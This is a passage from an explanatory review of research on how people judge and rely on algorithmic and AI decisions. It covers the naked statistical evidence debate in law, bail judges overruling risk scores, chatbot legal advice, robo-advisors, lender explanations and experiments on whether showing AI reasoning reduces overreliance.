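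People with something to gain or lose may be less principled. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) studied workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where a "Masters" qualification gives some workers access to better-paid tasks. The researchers described a new algorithm for awarding the qualification, asked 579 workers for their IDs and told each one whether they had passed. They had assigned the results at random, and told the workers so afterwards.

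Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Ratings were only 0.40 points lower among workers who were shown that the algorithm made far more errors for some groups than others, for instance 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. A worker who passed under the biased algorithm would therefore typically have given a higher fairness rating than a worker who failed under the unbiased one.

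Part of the effect may be reasonable, because a worker with a good record who fails has some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. But failing also lowered ratings among workers who had expected to fail, so self-interest probably explains at least some of the effect.

How the organisation built the algorithm made little difference to its ratings. Publishing its features and accuracy, involving staff in the design or having a person review each decision had no significant overall effect. Together with other details of its development, these explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Transparency lowered ratings of the biased algorithm, which may be good, since people should think less of a biased algorithm when they know more about it.

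Outcomes may also have influenced the ratings in Chen and colleagues' first experiment. Participants rated the human arbitrator in the camera dispute at 3.6, compared with 4.6 for the human judge in the bail case and 5.0 in the sentencing case. The procedures were similar, so the most likely reason for the lower rating is that many participants thought John deserved his refund. The difference between the camera and bail cases is more than twice the gap between humans and algorithms. This is a problem for any authority that uses satisfaction surveys to judge whether its procedures are fair, because the answers will depend heavily on how many people got what they wanted.

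### When a probability isn't enough for a verdict

Long before anyone tested AI judges, legal scholars had noticed that people resist some kinds of accurate evidence. In 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells asked people to act as jurors in a civil case. Mrs Prob, who was colour-blind, was suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus had run over her dog. The only other buses on that road belonged to the Grey Bus Company. Some jurors learned that 80% of the bus traffic on the road was blue. Others learned that an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away had recorded a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that his records were right 80% of the time.

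Both groups thought the Blue Bus Company was probably responsible, which is supposed to be enough in a civil case, where the standard is "more likely than not". But *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) recounts that jurors were far more likely to hold the company liable if they had heard about the attendant. The other jurors were reluctant to act on a conclusion they thought just as likely, and their reluctance didn't come from doubts about a machine or its workings.

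The two kinds of evidence do differ in one way that probability theory can express. Roush (2020), in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, frames the problem as a question about likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence would be if each possible explanation were true. The attendant is four times as likely to write "blue" if the bus was blue (80% against 20%). If a juror starts out thinking that either company is equally likely to be responsible, his record takes her to 80%:

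P(blue | record) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The traffic figures would be the same whichever company had hit the dog. Based on them, the juror is 80% sure before anybody has looked into the accident.

In 2012, the philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher used a similar idea in what is probably the best defence of the jurors. Evidence is sensitive, roughly, if it would have been different had the conclusion been false, which is true of the attendant's record but not of the traffic figures. But they recognised that sensitivity alone isn't enough to defend the jurors. As the philosopher Ross paraphrases the worry, statistics may "lack certain epistemic properties", but it isn't clear why the law should care. A court could follow whichever evidence is right more often.

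They answer that requiring evidence of what a defendant did gives people a reason to obey the law. Suppose 1,000 people are watching a match, only 20 of them bought tickets, and the tickets leave no record. If the stadium can successfully sue any spectator because 98% of them didn't pay, a spectator gains nothing by buying a ticket, since the court will hold her liable anyway. If the court instead requires evidence such as her having climbed over the fence, the penalty depends on what she did, so she has a reason to buy a ticket.

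The argument from incentives works well against statistical evidence in the stadium case, but in the bus case, which made the puzzle famous, it supports using the statistics. Suppose there are 100 accidents a year in which nobody can identify the bus, and blue buses cause 80 of them. If courts reject the traffic figures, neither company ever pays, so neither has a financial reason to drive more carefully. If courts always hold the Blue Bus Company liable, they are wrong 20 times instead of 80, and the company saves money with every accident it prevents. The Grey Bus Company still pays nothing for its 20 accidents, but the incentives are better than if courts rejected the figures.

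Ross says that defending liability in the bus case is "heretical" among philosophers, though he notes that following the statistics is a reliable way to reach correct verdicts. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics can be enough even for a criminal conviction.

Sensitivity also doesn't explain the jurors' decisions well. In another version of the case, tyre tracks at the scene matched eight of the Blue Bus Company's ten buses and two of the Grey Bus Company's ten. This evidence is sensitive, since a grey bus would probably have left different tracks, and it is exactly as strong as the attendant's record. But jurors were reluctant to hold the Blue Bus Company liable here too.

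*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) tested other explanations for jurors' reluctance to find a defendant liable on statistics alone. One was that people would rather rely on another person's belief than on a number. According to Tripp, however, jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion that the Blue Bus Company was responsible as readily as a human witness's testimony. The best-supported explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent, but even this accounted for only part of their reluctance. If the computer result carries over to modern AI, a court that reports a program's conclusion may meet less resistance than one that reports only a percentage, even when both are equally likely to be right.

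In *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985), the law professor Charles Nesson argued that the public should be able to accept a verdict as a statement about what happened, not about the strength of the evidence. If a court finds that the company's bus killed the dog, people learn that careless drivers have to pay. They learn much less if it finds that the bus probably did so, given the traffic figures, because that sounds like a bet. In *Agent Orange Meets the Blue Bus* (1986), he added that lawyers don't use "probability" as a hard-edged mathematical concept.

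In Nesson's argument, process legitimacy has value apart from outcome accuracy, but a verdict based on the attendant's record has the same one-in-five chance of being wrong. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* discusses several objections to statistical evidence. One is that the legal system shouldn't "proclaim its willingness" to hold people liable while admitting uncertainty. Leaving out the percentage would meet that objection, but it wouldn't prevent any wrong verdicts. Another objection is that statistics don't treat defendants as unique individuals, which resembles patients' fear that a medical AI will treat them as an average case.

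### Judges who overrule risk scores

Judges who decide on bail have to estimate how likely a defendant is to flee or commit a crime if released. Many American courts give them a risk score to help. Judges are usually free to ignore the score, so researchers can compare their decisions with it.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores for felony sentencing. They report that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

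One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the scores rated as high-risk. Their leniency makes sentences match the risk of reoffending less closely, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence may agree with the prediction and still think a long sentence would be unjust. A researcher who counts every departure from the score as an error will underestimate such a judge.

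Bail is a better test of accuracy because the decision depends more on prediction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They addressed this by comparing judges who handle similar cases, since some release defendants whom others would have kept in jail.

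"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled its recommendations. For most of these judges, the decisions to overrule were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overruled it. Compared with the other judges, they seemed to make better use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have and to be less likely to overreact to striking events.

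The freedom to overrule the algorithm therefore made most of these judges less accurate, but abolishing it would also have deprived the courts of the good judgment of the remaining tenth. A court could use judges' records to decide who should have more discretion. Many judges might resist being evaluated by their results, for the same reasons that people resist algorithms.

In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's survey, people gave the highest fairness ratings to a human who treats a machine's prediction as one piece of information among others, partly because they thought this would be accurate. The bail judges worked in much this way, but most of them made decisions less accurate when they departed from the recommendation. The survey covered other kinds of decision, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, an authority that keeps a human in charge to reassure the public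 may not be improving its decisions.

Neither study of judges tested whether a better explanation of the scores would have led to better decisions. Most people in the citizens' juries voted against the unexplained system for criminal justice, and some hoped that explanations would expose bias in the data. An explanation could help a judge by exposing such bias or by showing which facts the score had left out. It could equally give her more grounds for overruling a correct recommendation.

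### Acting on legal advice from a chatbot

People who would object to an AI judge may still be willing to take legal advice from an AI. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 288 people who weren't lawyers. Participants read answers to legal questions, some by lawyers and some by a large language model, and rated how willing they would be to act on them. When they didn't know who had written the answers, they were significantly more willing to act on the model's, and a second experiment confirmed this. When they knew, they were about equally willing to act on either.

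In the third experiment, participants tried to tell which answers came from the model. They did only slightly better than chance, scoring about 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Some participants in the first two experiments may therefore have preferred the model's advice even though they suspected its source, but many probably did not suspect it.

The style of the answers may partly explain the result. The model used more complex language, while the lawyers wrote longer answers in simpler words. If people expect legal advice to sound complicated, the model's answers may have sounded more like a lawyer's than the lawyers' own answers did, though that is a poor guide to their quality.

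Several things may explain why people are more open to AI here than in a courtroom. Unlike a defendant who has been sentenced, a client can ignore the advice or ask somebody else. The model's advice also included reasons in ordinary prose, whereas in half of Chen and colleagues' cases the algorithm's reasoning was too complex to describe simply. And the participants weren't in a real legal dispute, so bad advice wouldn't have harmed them.

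The experiments measured people's willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was correct. If the model's answers were as good as the lawyers', people who preferred them lost nothing and could have saved a legal fee. If the answers were worse, preferring them would be overreliance, and a person without a lawyer might not discover the mistake until it was too late to appeal.

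## Investors, lenders and borrowers

Investors can see their returns, which makes finance a good place to test whether people stop caring about reasoning once they can see results. In one experiment, people choosing between a human fund manager and an algorithm cared mainly about returns. But bank customers followed identical advice more often when a banker had worked on it, and clients of an automated service were more likely to leave after the market fell. Returns also vary so much that they are poor evidence of skill over any period an investor can wait for. Results are easier to check in lending, but people whose pay depends on repayment sometimes avoid explanations, while rejected borrowers have a legal right to some explanation.

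### Choosing who gives the advice

In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults choose whether their pay would depend on the returns of a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They found no evidence of algorithm aversion. Participants cared about returns but had no strong preference between the manager and the algorithm, and they didn't lose confidence in the algorithm any faster than in the manager after seeing it err. This differs from the results of Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, perhaps because people expect any investor to have bad years.

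A field experiment in Germany found that the source of advice matters. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained an AI system to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time on loans it hadn't seen. Then 27 bankers looked at its risk ratings and made their own recommendations, which differed from the AI's in 30% of cases but were about as accurate.

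Next, 130 customers at two branches received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, first alone and then with advice. The researchers told some that the advice came from AI, others that it came from a banker working with AI, and the rest that it came from a banker. For the four loans on which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79.2% of the time if a banker had worked with the AI and 68.3% if it came from AI alone. Customers who thought a banker had worked without AI followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI, so customers seem to have valued the banker's involvement rather than the combination. The preference was clear for riskier loans (21 percentage points) but not statistically significant for safer ones (9 points).

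In a follow-up online experiment, all participants received the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time, but they still relied more on the banker with AI. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that participants did so because they expected better advice. The banker's involvement seems to have increased their emotional trust, which is comfort with the advisor rather than belief in its competence.

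The bank's customers benefited from their preference for a banker because the advice was right about seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were 45% higher with a banker involved, though their method heavily weights customers who lost nearly all of their stake. They warn that the same effect would hurt customers if the advice were bad. Rules that require human involvement are meant to protect consumers, but here the banker made the advice more persuasive without making it more accurate.

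### Explaining automated advice

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, tested explanations in a computer game played for real money. Participants ran a lemonade stand for 14 days and decided each day how many cups to make, based on a weather forecast and the price of lemons. From the third day, they could also take advice. The researchers told one group that a human expert gave the advice and four groups that an algorithm did. The first algorithm group got no explanation. The second read that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands, and the third read that it also used the player's own sales and market demand. The fourth read that the algorithm used the several years of data and was 90% certain.

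The algorithm gave perfect advice until day 7, when it advised everyone to make ten cups and there was no demand. At first, more people took the advice if it came with a claim of 90% certainty. The type of explanation mattered less while the advice was perfect. After the failure, use of the advice fell substantially less with the more detailed explanations, including the certainty figure. Participants were also willing to pay more for the algorithm's advice if it came with an explanation.

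This is some evidence that people care less about the reasons for advice when the results are good, at least while the results are flawless. But the explanation that worked best at the start was mostly a claim about accuracy. It may also have reduced the effect of the failure, because a player who expects the algorithm to be right 90% of the time can attribute one miss to the other 10%. None of the explanations described how the advice was actually produced. Apart from the planned failure, the game set the advice equal to the coming demand, without using the years of data.

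In a real financial service, an explanation had no such benefit. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, ran a randomised trial on a leading French robo-advisor, a program that recommends an investment portfolio and often manages it too. New clients filled in a questionnaire and received a risk score from 2 (a portfolio mostly in funds that protect the investor's capital) to 10 (entirely in shares). About half also saw a bar chart of the factors behind the score, such as how long people with that score typically planned to invest and how they felt about risk. Across 4,645 contracts, clients accepted the recommended score 55.3% of the time with the chart and 54.6% without it. With a sample this large, the chart is unlikely to have raised acceptance by more than about four percentage points.

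Clients who rejected the recommendation mostly wanted more risk, choosing a higher score in 1,645 cases and a lower one in 448. Nearly three-quarters of those who changed a recommended score of 8 chose 10. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that many had decided on a portfolio before they saw any advice. The odds of accepting were 37% higher on a phone than on a computer, and 39% higher for first-time users than for returning ones. Both differences are correlations, but they are far larger than the effect of the chart.

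The chart described the typical client with a given score but didn't show how people's own answers had produced their scores. A chart that did might have worked better. The advice also differs from that in the lemonade game, where a player finds out the same day whether six cups was the right number. How much risk to take depends partly on taste, and no later result can prove the recommendation right.

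### Who adopts robo-advice and who leaves

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied investors who were offered a tool that builds portfolios from their holdings and preferences. Adopters resembled non-adopters in age and other demographics, but they had more money invested and traded more. The benefits depended on what they owned before. In the 2018 working paper by D'Acunto and colleagues, adopters who had held fewer than five stocks became more diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. In that paper, adopters also had better risk-adjusted performance than non-adopters, so they weren't obviously the investors who needed the tool most.

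Advisorpedia's *Getting Financial Advice in the Age of AI* reports a survey in which 52% of Americans preferred to talk to a human for financial advice and 10% would choose an AI tool alone.

Many services combine an algorithm with a human advisor. *Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-Advice* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 55,000 clients of a Vanguard service in which an algorithm manages the portfolio while a human advisor explains it and helps with matters such as estate planning. The advisors had virtually no influence on the portfolios. Vanguard assigned them by availability, which is close to random, so the researchers could compare clients whose advisors were good at retaining their other clients to those whose advisors weren't.

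| Clients who left per month | After the market rose | After the market fell |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor with low client retention | 0.37% | 0.51% |
| Advisor with high client retention | 0.28% | 0.30% |

Clients of low-retention advisors were 37% more likely to leave after a month in which the market had fallen, while a fall made almost no difference to whether clients of high-retention advisors left. A falling market is weak evidence against an algorithm because it lowers the value of almost any portfolio that holds shares. The high-retention advisors kept clients from acting on that evidence without changing the results those clients saw.

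Greig and colleagues explain this with a model in which clients learn how good the algorithm is from its returns. The weight a client gives to a new return depends on how precise the return is as a signal, compared with how sure she was beforehand. Precision is one divided by the variance. Suppose she expects the algorithm to beat her alternative by 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 points around that guess, and yearly results vary by 10 points. Then the weight on one year's result is:

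(1/10²) / (1/2² + 1/10²) = 0.01 / 0.26 ≈ 4%

If the year turns out 10 points worse than she expected, she should lower her estimate by about 0.4 points, from 2% to 1.6%. One bad month should change it much less. In this model, clients who leave after a bad month must already have been very unsure, and Greig and colleagues estimate that a high-retention advisor removes about 90% of this uncertainty.

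The pattern has other possible explanations. A client frightened by falling shares might leave without having changed her mind about the algorithm, and a good advisor might simply calm her down. Long-standing clients reacted less to falls, which fits the learning model but would also happen if the most nervous clients had already left. Turmoil doesn't always put people off advice, either. *Robo-Advisor Adoption, Willingness to Pay, and Trust* (Ben-David and Sade, 2019), later extended to cover the pandemic, found that people became more willing to adopt financial advisors when COVID-19 broke out.

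### Why a good record can mislead

Suppose a fund manager really does beat the market benchmark by 2% a year on average, but the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Statisticians usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they rule out luck. The t-statistic is the average outperformance divided by its standard error, which is the yearly variation divided by the square root of the number of years, T:

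t = 2 / (10 / √T) = 0.2 × √T

For t to reach 2, √T must be 10, so it takes (2 × 10 / 2)² = 100 years. Even then, the manager has only a 50% chance of reaching 2, because the formula gives the average result. Using monthly returns doesn't help, because the extra data points are offset by more noise in each one relative to the manager's monthly advantage.

| Years of results | Typical t-statistic of the skilled manager | Chance that a manager with no skill averages at least 2% above the benchmark |
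|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 26% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2% |

If skill is rare, a good record is even weaker evidence of it. If 100 of 1,000 managers have this skill and the other 900 have none, about 50 of the skilled managers and about 237 of the others will average at least 2% above the benchmark over ten years. An investor who picks one of these 287 managers at random has a 17% chance of getting a skilled one.

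Other kinds of advice are far easier to check. An advisor who gets 90% of diagnoses right will typically be two standard errors above 80% after only 36 cases. Loan decisions are also easier to check than share portfolios, because a lender makes thousands of separate decisions. Yang and colleagues could test their model on more than 100,000 past loans. But a lender learns only how the loans it granted turned out, not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

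AI advisors make the problem worse because developers replace their models long before the models have a meaningful investment record. A developer can test a new language model on past markets, but the model can do well from memory if its training text describes what happened in them. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people who had no track record to judge by picked the better of two AI agents no more often than chance.

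People also read too much into single results. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was due to luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose doctor decided to operate. The operation would relieve the pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. People rated the doctor's decision as better when they read that the patient had survived than when he had died. They already knew the risk, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. They also tended to agree that results shouldn't affect such judgments.

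A client who doesn't know what her advisor knew can treat a loss as weak evidence that the advisor overlooked something, but it is a mistake to treat it as strong evidence. Participants in Germann and Merkle's experiment had this problem too. They cared about returns but couldn't tell whether skill or luck had produced them.

For investments, the process can be better evidence than the track record. An investor can see today what fees a portfolio charges and whether it is spread across many companies, but she would need decades of returns to learn as much from its performance. D'Acunto and colleagues' results suggest that many people have the most to gain from diversification.

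### What lenders will pay for an explanation

Chan's experiments tested whether people acting as loan officers want to know why an AI system calls a borrower risky. The main experiment had 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). Each considered two unemployed people who had asked a US lender for $10,000 and who had a real stake in the decision. The AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the borrower it rated safer, or override it and approve both loans.

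Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Some participants had a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others could earn $1 if the loan was repaid. Chan found that the repayment bonus made people more likely to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The gap was largest when participants knew that the explanation might involve race and gender. It almost disappeared when Chan replaced those details with arbitrary ones, such as whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even.

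So these people were selective about the information they avoided. An explanation showing that race and gender had raised the predicted risk made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to override the AI and treat the borrowers equally. For someone whose pay depended on repayment, being fair could mean giving up money, and the easiest way to avoid that choice was not to look at the explanation. When other participants could reduce the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation, they imposed penalties about 50% larger if that person had chosen not to look.

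The AI's prediction could have been accurate and still have relied on race. People who skipped the explanation didn't necessarily make worse forecasts of repayment, and those who overrode the AI may have cost the lender money. Their choices are evidence about how much money people will give up for fairness, and about who bears the loss. A rejected borrower loses nothing by learning the reasons, so a system that lets the lender decide whether to request an explanation will probably produce too few for borrowers.

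Chan designed a second experiment to measure how much people value an explanation when fairness isn't at stake. Participants predicted whether a real applicant, who hadn't worked for two years, had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high risk. They could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main factor behind the label. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the explanation at that price. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the explanation is worth to them.

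After the first bid, participants learned for free that the applicant had spent the two years on an accredited training programme. They then bid again. This news should make the explanation more valuable, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the employment gap is the reason for half of all such labels. Without the news, an applicant has a 70% chance of default whatever the reason, so the best prediction is always "default" and an explanation can't improve it. Suppose the training programme lowers the chance of default to 20% if the gap was the reason, but leaves it at 70% if it wasn't. Without the explanation, the overall chance of default is now 45%, so the best prediction is "repaid", which is right 55% of the time. With the explanation, the participant can predict "repaid" when the gap was the reason and "default" when it wasn't, and be right 75% of the time.

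In *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), participants' bids nevertheless fell by 25.6% after the news, but rose by 23.7% among people whom Chan first guided through the logic. Under the preregistered design, everyone bid first without the news and then with it, so boredom or satisfied curiosity could have lowered the second bid. The guided participants bid in the same order, however, which suggests that the others mainly failed to see how the two pieces of information fitted together. They may have thought the news had already answered their question.

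This matters for real loan officers, who often know something about an applicant that a model doesn't. They can use that knowledge well only if they know whether the model's rating depends on the same fact. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. Most of the bail judges in the previous section did worse when they overruled an algorithm, so the freedom to disagree seems useful only if something helps people choose when to disagree.

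### The reasons lenders owe borrowers

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. It must either state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she didn't meet the required score or its internal standards. The reasons must also be the ones the lender actually relied on, so the rules require a degree of faithfulness that Henning and Langenbach's participants had no way to check.

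The rules require much less than a full account of the model. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, a lender can name "length of residence" as a reason without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason on the grounds that its algorithm is too complex to understand. A lender can still use a black-box model, but it needs a reliable way to identify which factors led to each refusal. If it uses a second, simpler model for this, it faces the problem Rudin describes, that the second model can match the first one's decisions using different factors.

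A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer wasn't creditworthy enough. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the EU's data protection regulation entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result.

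Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand them. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

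A US notice lists the factors behind a refusal, whereas the European court's suggestion resembles Henning and Langenbach's counterfactual letters, which described what would have led to a different decision. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that people preferred a ranking of the most important factors to a counterfactual when a loan was approved, but had no significant preference among three formats when it was refused. A list of factors can help an applicant spot a mistake, while a counterfactual shows her what to change before she applies again.

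Sometimes the person who explains a decision had no part in making it. Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* describes a large German bank where an AI system fully automated loan approvals. Researchers followed the bank from 2019 to 2025. Loan officers couldn't override the system, but they had to justify its refusals to customers, usually with a few technical bullet points from the system. Even if a customer convinced the officer that one of those points was wrong, the officer couldn't approve the loan.

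## What showing the reasoning does to reliance

Hospitals, courts and lenders want reasons for an AI's advice partly so that people can catch its mistakes. For this to work, people who see the reasoning have to follow the advice more when it is right and less when it is wrong. In most experiments, they follow it more in both cases. Showing the reasoning has reduced overreliance mainly when it made mistakes easy to spot.

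### Two rates to compare

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's advice when it is right and correcting it when it is wrong. People overrely when they accept wrong advice and underrely when they fail to accept right advice. To measure both errors, a researcher needs the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they follow.

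For yes-or-no questions, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer, so the two rates determine how often people are right:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is how often the advisor is right, a is the share of right advice that people follow, and b is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Suppose an explanation raises both a and b by 10 percentage points. If the advisor is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 8 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10), although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the advisor is right half the time, people's accuracy doesn't change. An explanation can therefore improve decisions just by being persuasive, as long as the advisor is usually right. The gap between a and b, which is zero for someone who follows all advice, is a better measure of whether people can tell when to follow it.

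People can also agree with an AI without relying on it. Someone who would have chosen the same wrong answer alone still counts as following wrong advice. Some experiments deal with this by recording people's answers before they see the AI's.

### Early findings

Researchers first tested transparency on simple statistical models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, including how much it added for each bathroom, while others got the same predictions without the formula. People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely, even for ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates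 more accurate.

One test apartment had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and valued the apartment at $1.5 million, which was almost certainly far too much. People who saw the formula could see the cause of the mistake, yet in the first two experiments they corrected it less than people who didn't see the formula. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and this difference didn't appear. In the fourth, it disappeared when participants saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who saw the formula had so much to take in that they overlooked the strange layout.

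Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In those studies, the AI was more accurate than people were, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have helped. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

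Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in a review or a short written argument for an answer. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them.

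Explanations had little effect overall because they tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's choice made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could already see those mistakes themselves.

Language models also pose a problem because they can explain any answer fluently and at any length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more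 accurate.

The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models' confidence was low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants could reasonably have expected better. But that doesn't explain the effect of length. When the researchers reworded the explanations to sound uncertain whenever the model's confidence was low, participants' estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

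### When people know something the AI doesn't

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and products often show users a shortened version. Seeing the reasoning could help doctors and loan officers, who often know something about a case that the AI doesn't, spot where its advice goes wrong. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers.

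Participants first studied ten past hiring decisions. They then decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, once alone and again after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI saw the same two scores, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others in the formula for the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score. One group saw no reasoning with the recommendations, one saw a single paragraph and one saw three lines of argument.

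| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant has the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained when participants got the extra score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When people and the AI had the same information, the AI was more accurate, so the extra agreement made people's decisions modestly more accurate. Once people also had the personality score, they could do better than the AI, and the same tendency to agree became a disadvantage. After they got the score, agreement with the AI fell by 11.5 points among those who saw no reasoning, but by only about 9 points among those who did. Participants had already made their own decisions before they saw the AI's, so they weren't using it to avoid thinking about the candidate.

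The smaller gains in accuracy probably overstate the harm, because people who saw reasoning started from a slightly higher level. When they had the same information as the AI, they agreed with it 1.3 points more often if the reasoning was brief and 2.0 points more often if it was extensive. If the reasoning only turned disagreement into agreement, it can't have raised their accuracy by more than those amounts. On this assumption, showing reasoning to people who had the personality score reduced their accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points if it was brief and by 1.2 to 3.2 points if it was extensive. These losses are small, and people gained far more accuracy from the extra score.

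The reasoning was also tidier than Gemini's original. For the extensive version, the researchers had a model turn the original into three reasons that supported the final decision. For the brief version, they asked for a clear decision that didn't sound difficult. These edits removed signs of doubt that might have made people more careful, so they might react differently to raw reasoning. However, the summaries in commercial products are edited too.

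### Which explanations people choose

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which people made good use of AI advice. In the tournament, 23 experienced players had 16 AI systems as teammates. For each of 1,440 question parts, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, which is better than always picking the best available AI answer (77.6%).

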